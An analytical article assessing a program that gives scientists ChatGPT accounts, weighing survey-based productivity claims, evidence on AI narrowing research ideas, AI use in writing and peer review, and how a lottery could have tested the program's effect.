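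Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, with 31% expecting the ten-year discovery to take three years or less, compared with 28% in computing and 10% in engineering. These groups must have been small. If the 250 respondents were spread evenly over seven fields, each field would have about 36 people, and the gap between mathematics and computing would be one person. The gap with engineering would be seven or eight, so it may be real. It also makes sense, because engineers have to build and test things, and AI can't yet do much to shorten physical tests such as a six-month fatigue test on a steel beam.

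### How far to trust the estimates

Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the productivity figures. According to 许, who summarised the *Nature* article, Glynn said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. Nobody in the survey did the same analysis both with and without AI, so each respondent had to guess how long the work would have taken without it. She may remember that Codex wrote a script in ten minutes but forget that she spent an afternoon finding out why the script had dropped half her data.

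In the survey, 45.4% of respondents listed the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. Whether they included that time in their estimates makes a big difference. Suppose a researcher thinks a task would have taken 19 hours without AI and took 10 with it, a ratio of 1.9. If she left out three hours of checking, the true ratio is 19/13, or about 1.5.

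Glynn's objection casts more doubt on the exact numbers than on the idea that AI saves time. If respondents overestimated the ratio for coding by half, the true figure would still be about 1.9. The case that AI saves time on administration is much weaker, because overestimating that ratio by a third would remove nearly the whole gain.

The pilot's participants also chose to apply, so they probably like AI more than most scientists do. In a 2026 Nature poll of 1,907 scientists in 75 countries, nearly 48% felt negative towards AI, 30% felt positive and 22% were neutral. Only 23% thought AI tools were having a positive impact on research, while 31% thought the impact was negative. Scientists with strong opinions may also have been more likely to answer the poll. Its results don't strictly contradict the 98%, because a scientist can expect her field to move faster and also get worse.

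The pilot's participants were volunteers, as is everyone who applies in the November round, so the pilot is a reasonable guide to what new participants will report. It would be a bad guide for a university that planned to give accounts to its whole staff, including people who don't want them. New participants also get Plus, whereas the pilot used Pro seats, so they may not save as much time as someone who used the Pro models for her hardest problems.

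The most serious limitation is that the study has no comparison group, as EconoTimes pointed out. OpenAI asked participants to compare their work with having no AI at all, but few of them would have worked without AI if the program hadn't existed. Some would have bought a subscription, and others would have used the free version of ChatGPT, their university's account or a competitor's product. Suppose a chemist would have worked 1.6 times as fast with the free version as with no AI, and she works 1.9 times as fast with her Pro seat. The program then made her only about 1.2 times as fast as she would have been without it, even though her survey answer was accurate.

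For a researcher who had no other access, the whole gain may come from the program. It would therefore help if OpenAI published separate estimates for people who did and didn't have a paid AI account before joining. These would also show whether the program helps poorly funded scientists most, as OpenAI hopes.

### Do AI's suggestions narrow research?

Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worries that scientists who use AI to generate ideas may crowd into the same popular topics instead of exploring new ones, 许 reported. If thousands of biologists ask the same few models what to study next, they may get similar answers, and each may think she has found something new.

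Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, is a much larger survey and provides better evidence on this. Evans asked the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints, in fields from chemistry and medicine to the social sciences, to rate ideas that AI models had developed from the scientists' own work. The 6,749 who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering how new, feasible and likely to be true the ideas were, and whether the scientists would want to adopt them.

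The results support Bik only in part. Models that don't reason before answering produced a narrow set of similar ideas, but reasoning models explored a wider range. Participants in OpenAI's program can use reasoning models, so their risk is probably lower than that of someone who takes the first answer from a simpler chatbot. But none of the models proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that a suspected effect doesn't exist, without prompting. Humans do this more readily. Science needs null hypotheses because without them a field can spend years refining explanations for an effect that was never there.

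Scientists may add to the narrowing. They rated ideas higher when the ideas resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A scientist who asks for ten ideas and picks the most familiar one gains little variety, even if the other nine are original. Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions in the Google survey.

Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that after ChatGPT's release, the range of ideas shrank and claims of no effect became much rarer. The timing fits Bik's worry, but other things in science also changed over those years, and the papers predate the models now in the program.

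OpenAI's own figures are somewhat reassuring. In about 71% of the messages about ideas, the scientist brought their own problem or idea. That is a safer way to use AI than asking for a topic, although ChatGPT could still steer an unusual idea towards a common one while refining it. According to 许, Liao thinks AI has already helped scientists work faster, but that its effect on ideas is an important open question, including how many AI-generated ideas reach the final paper and what wider influence they have. Researchers can't answer this from the messages alone, because the messages stop long before publication.

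### Writing papers and judging other people's

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, thinks scientists use AI for writing far more often than they acknowledge it. Most journals allow AI if authors declare it, he said in 许's account, but few authors do. OpenAI's study supports his view that such use is widespread, because a large share of the messages involve writing and communication, but it doesn't measure how often scientists declare it. Some of those messages may also concern emails or talks, which journals wouldn't ask about.

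In July, OpenAI reported that a growing number of mathematics papers acknowledged ChatGPT's contribution. That is good news for openness, but the number could grow even as the proportion of users who declare their use falls. OpenAI could measure that proportion by asking volunteers to let it compare their ChatGPT accounts with their published papers, to see how many of those who drafted a paper with ChatGPT mentioned it in print.

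More than a quarter of the scientists used AI to assess manuscripts. Bik found this somewhat worrying because many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review. A reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into an AI tool is also sharing someone else's unpublished work without asking.

The figure could, however, include scientists who asked ChatGPT to criticise their own drafts before submitting them, which is sensible and breaks no confidence. Neither source explains whether OpenAI separated these cases from requests about other people's papers, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of scientists who break journals' rules. An automated tool could easily confuse the two, since a request to find a paper's weaknesses may look the same whoever wrote the paper.

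Lin was surprised that scientists used AI mostly to speed up research and to develop and expand their ideas, and less to make their reports better and more accurate. ChatGPT could check whether the numbers in a paper's text match those in its tables, or whether its conclusions go beyond its data. Busy authors tend to skip such tedious work. If participants put some of the time they saved into these checks, the program might raise the quality of papers as well as their number.

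### How the lottery could have tested the program

OpenAI's summer lottery could have provided the missing comparison group. A random draw among eligible applicants makes winners and losers similar on average in talent, ambition and enthusiasm for AI. If the winners later did better work by more than chance could explain, their seats would be the most likely reason. Applicants had also pointed OpenAI to one of their recent preprints, which would make their later papers easy to find.

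There were probably enough applicants for a good test. Suppose all 13,000 were eligible and OpenAI awarded 2,000 grants, leaving 11,000 people without one. Suppose also that researchers post three papers a year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) of three. The uncertainty in the difference between the groups, its standard error, would then be

3 × √(1/2,000 + 1/11,000) ≈ 0.07 papers a year.

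A study usually has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference 2.8 times that size, which here is 0.2 papers a year, or 7%. If Pro seats made whole projects nearly twice as fast, the effect would very likely show up.

Some losers would have used good AI anyway, by paying for it or by joining a winner's grant as collaborators. The standard correction in economics is to divide the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by the difference in their rates of use. For example, if 90% of winners and 40% of losers used a top plan, the lottery changed access for half of the winners. If winners posted an average of 0.2 more papers a year than losers, the effect on the people whose access changed would be 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4 papers a year. The correction works only if winning affected people's research solely through the AI they used, which seems reasonable here.

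The short comparison period would have been a bigger problem. OpenAI kept unsuccessful applicants eligible for later rounds, so some may have received Plus seats about three months after the winners got Pro. Most projects take longer than that to go from an idea to a paper. Once they had Plus, the comparison would still be useful, but it would measure the value of Pro and a head start over Plus, rather than the value of a seat over none.

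A good study would also need to measure more than the number of papers. Experts who didn't know who had won could score a sample of the papers for originality and care. Researchers could count corrections and retractions over the following years. They could also test Bik's worry by checking whether the winners' papers covered a narrower range of topics than the losers'. OpenAI would have to give outside researchers the list of entrants, with protections for the people on it, because nobody else knows who lost.

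The November queue is much less useful for this purpose. Early applicants probably differ from late ones in more than whether they get a grant, so any difference in their later work may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. If the grants run out, a researcher could compare the last few hundred applicants who received one with the first few hundred who missed out, since the two groups are probably fairly similar. But those groups would be small, and if the grants don't run out, there will be no second group.

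OpenAI can still run a fair test of Pro against Plus without turning anyone away. It could choose 1,000 of the new grant recipients at random, upgrade their own seats to Pro for a year, and compare their work with the work of those who stayed on Plus. At list price the upgrades would cost about $2.2 million, less than 1% of the company's commitment to outside science. The results would show whether Pro helps research enough to justify ten times the price, which laboratories will want to know when their free year ends.
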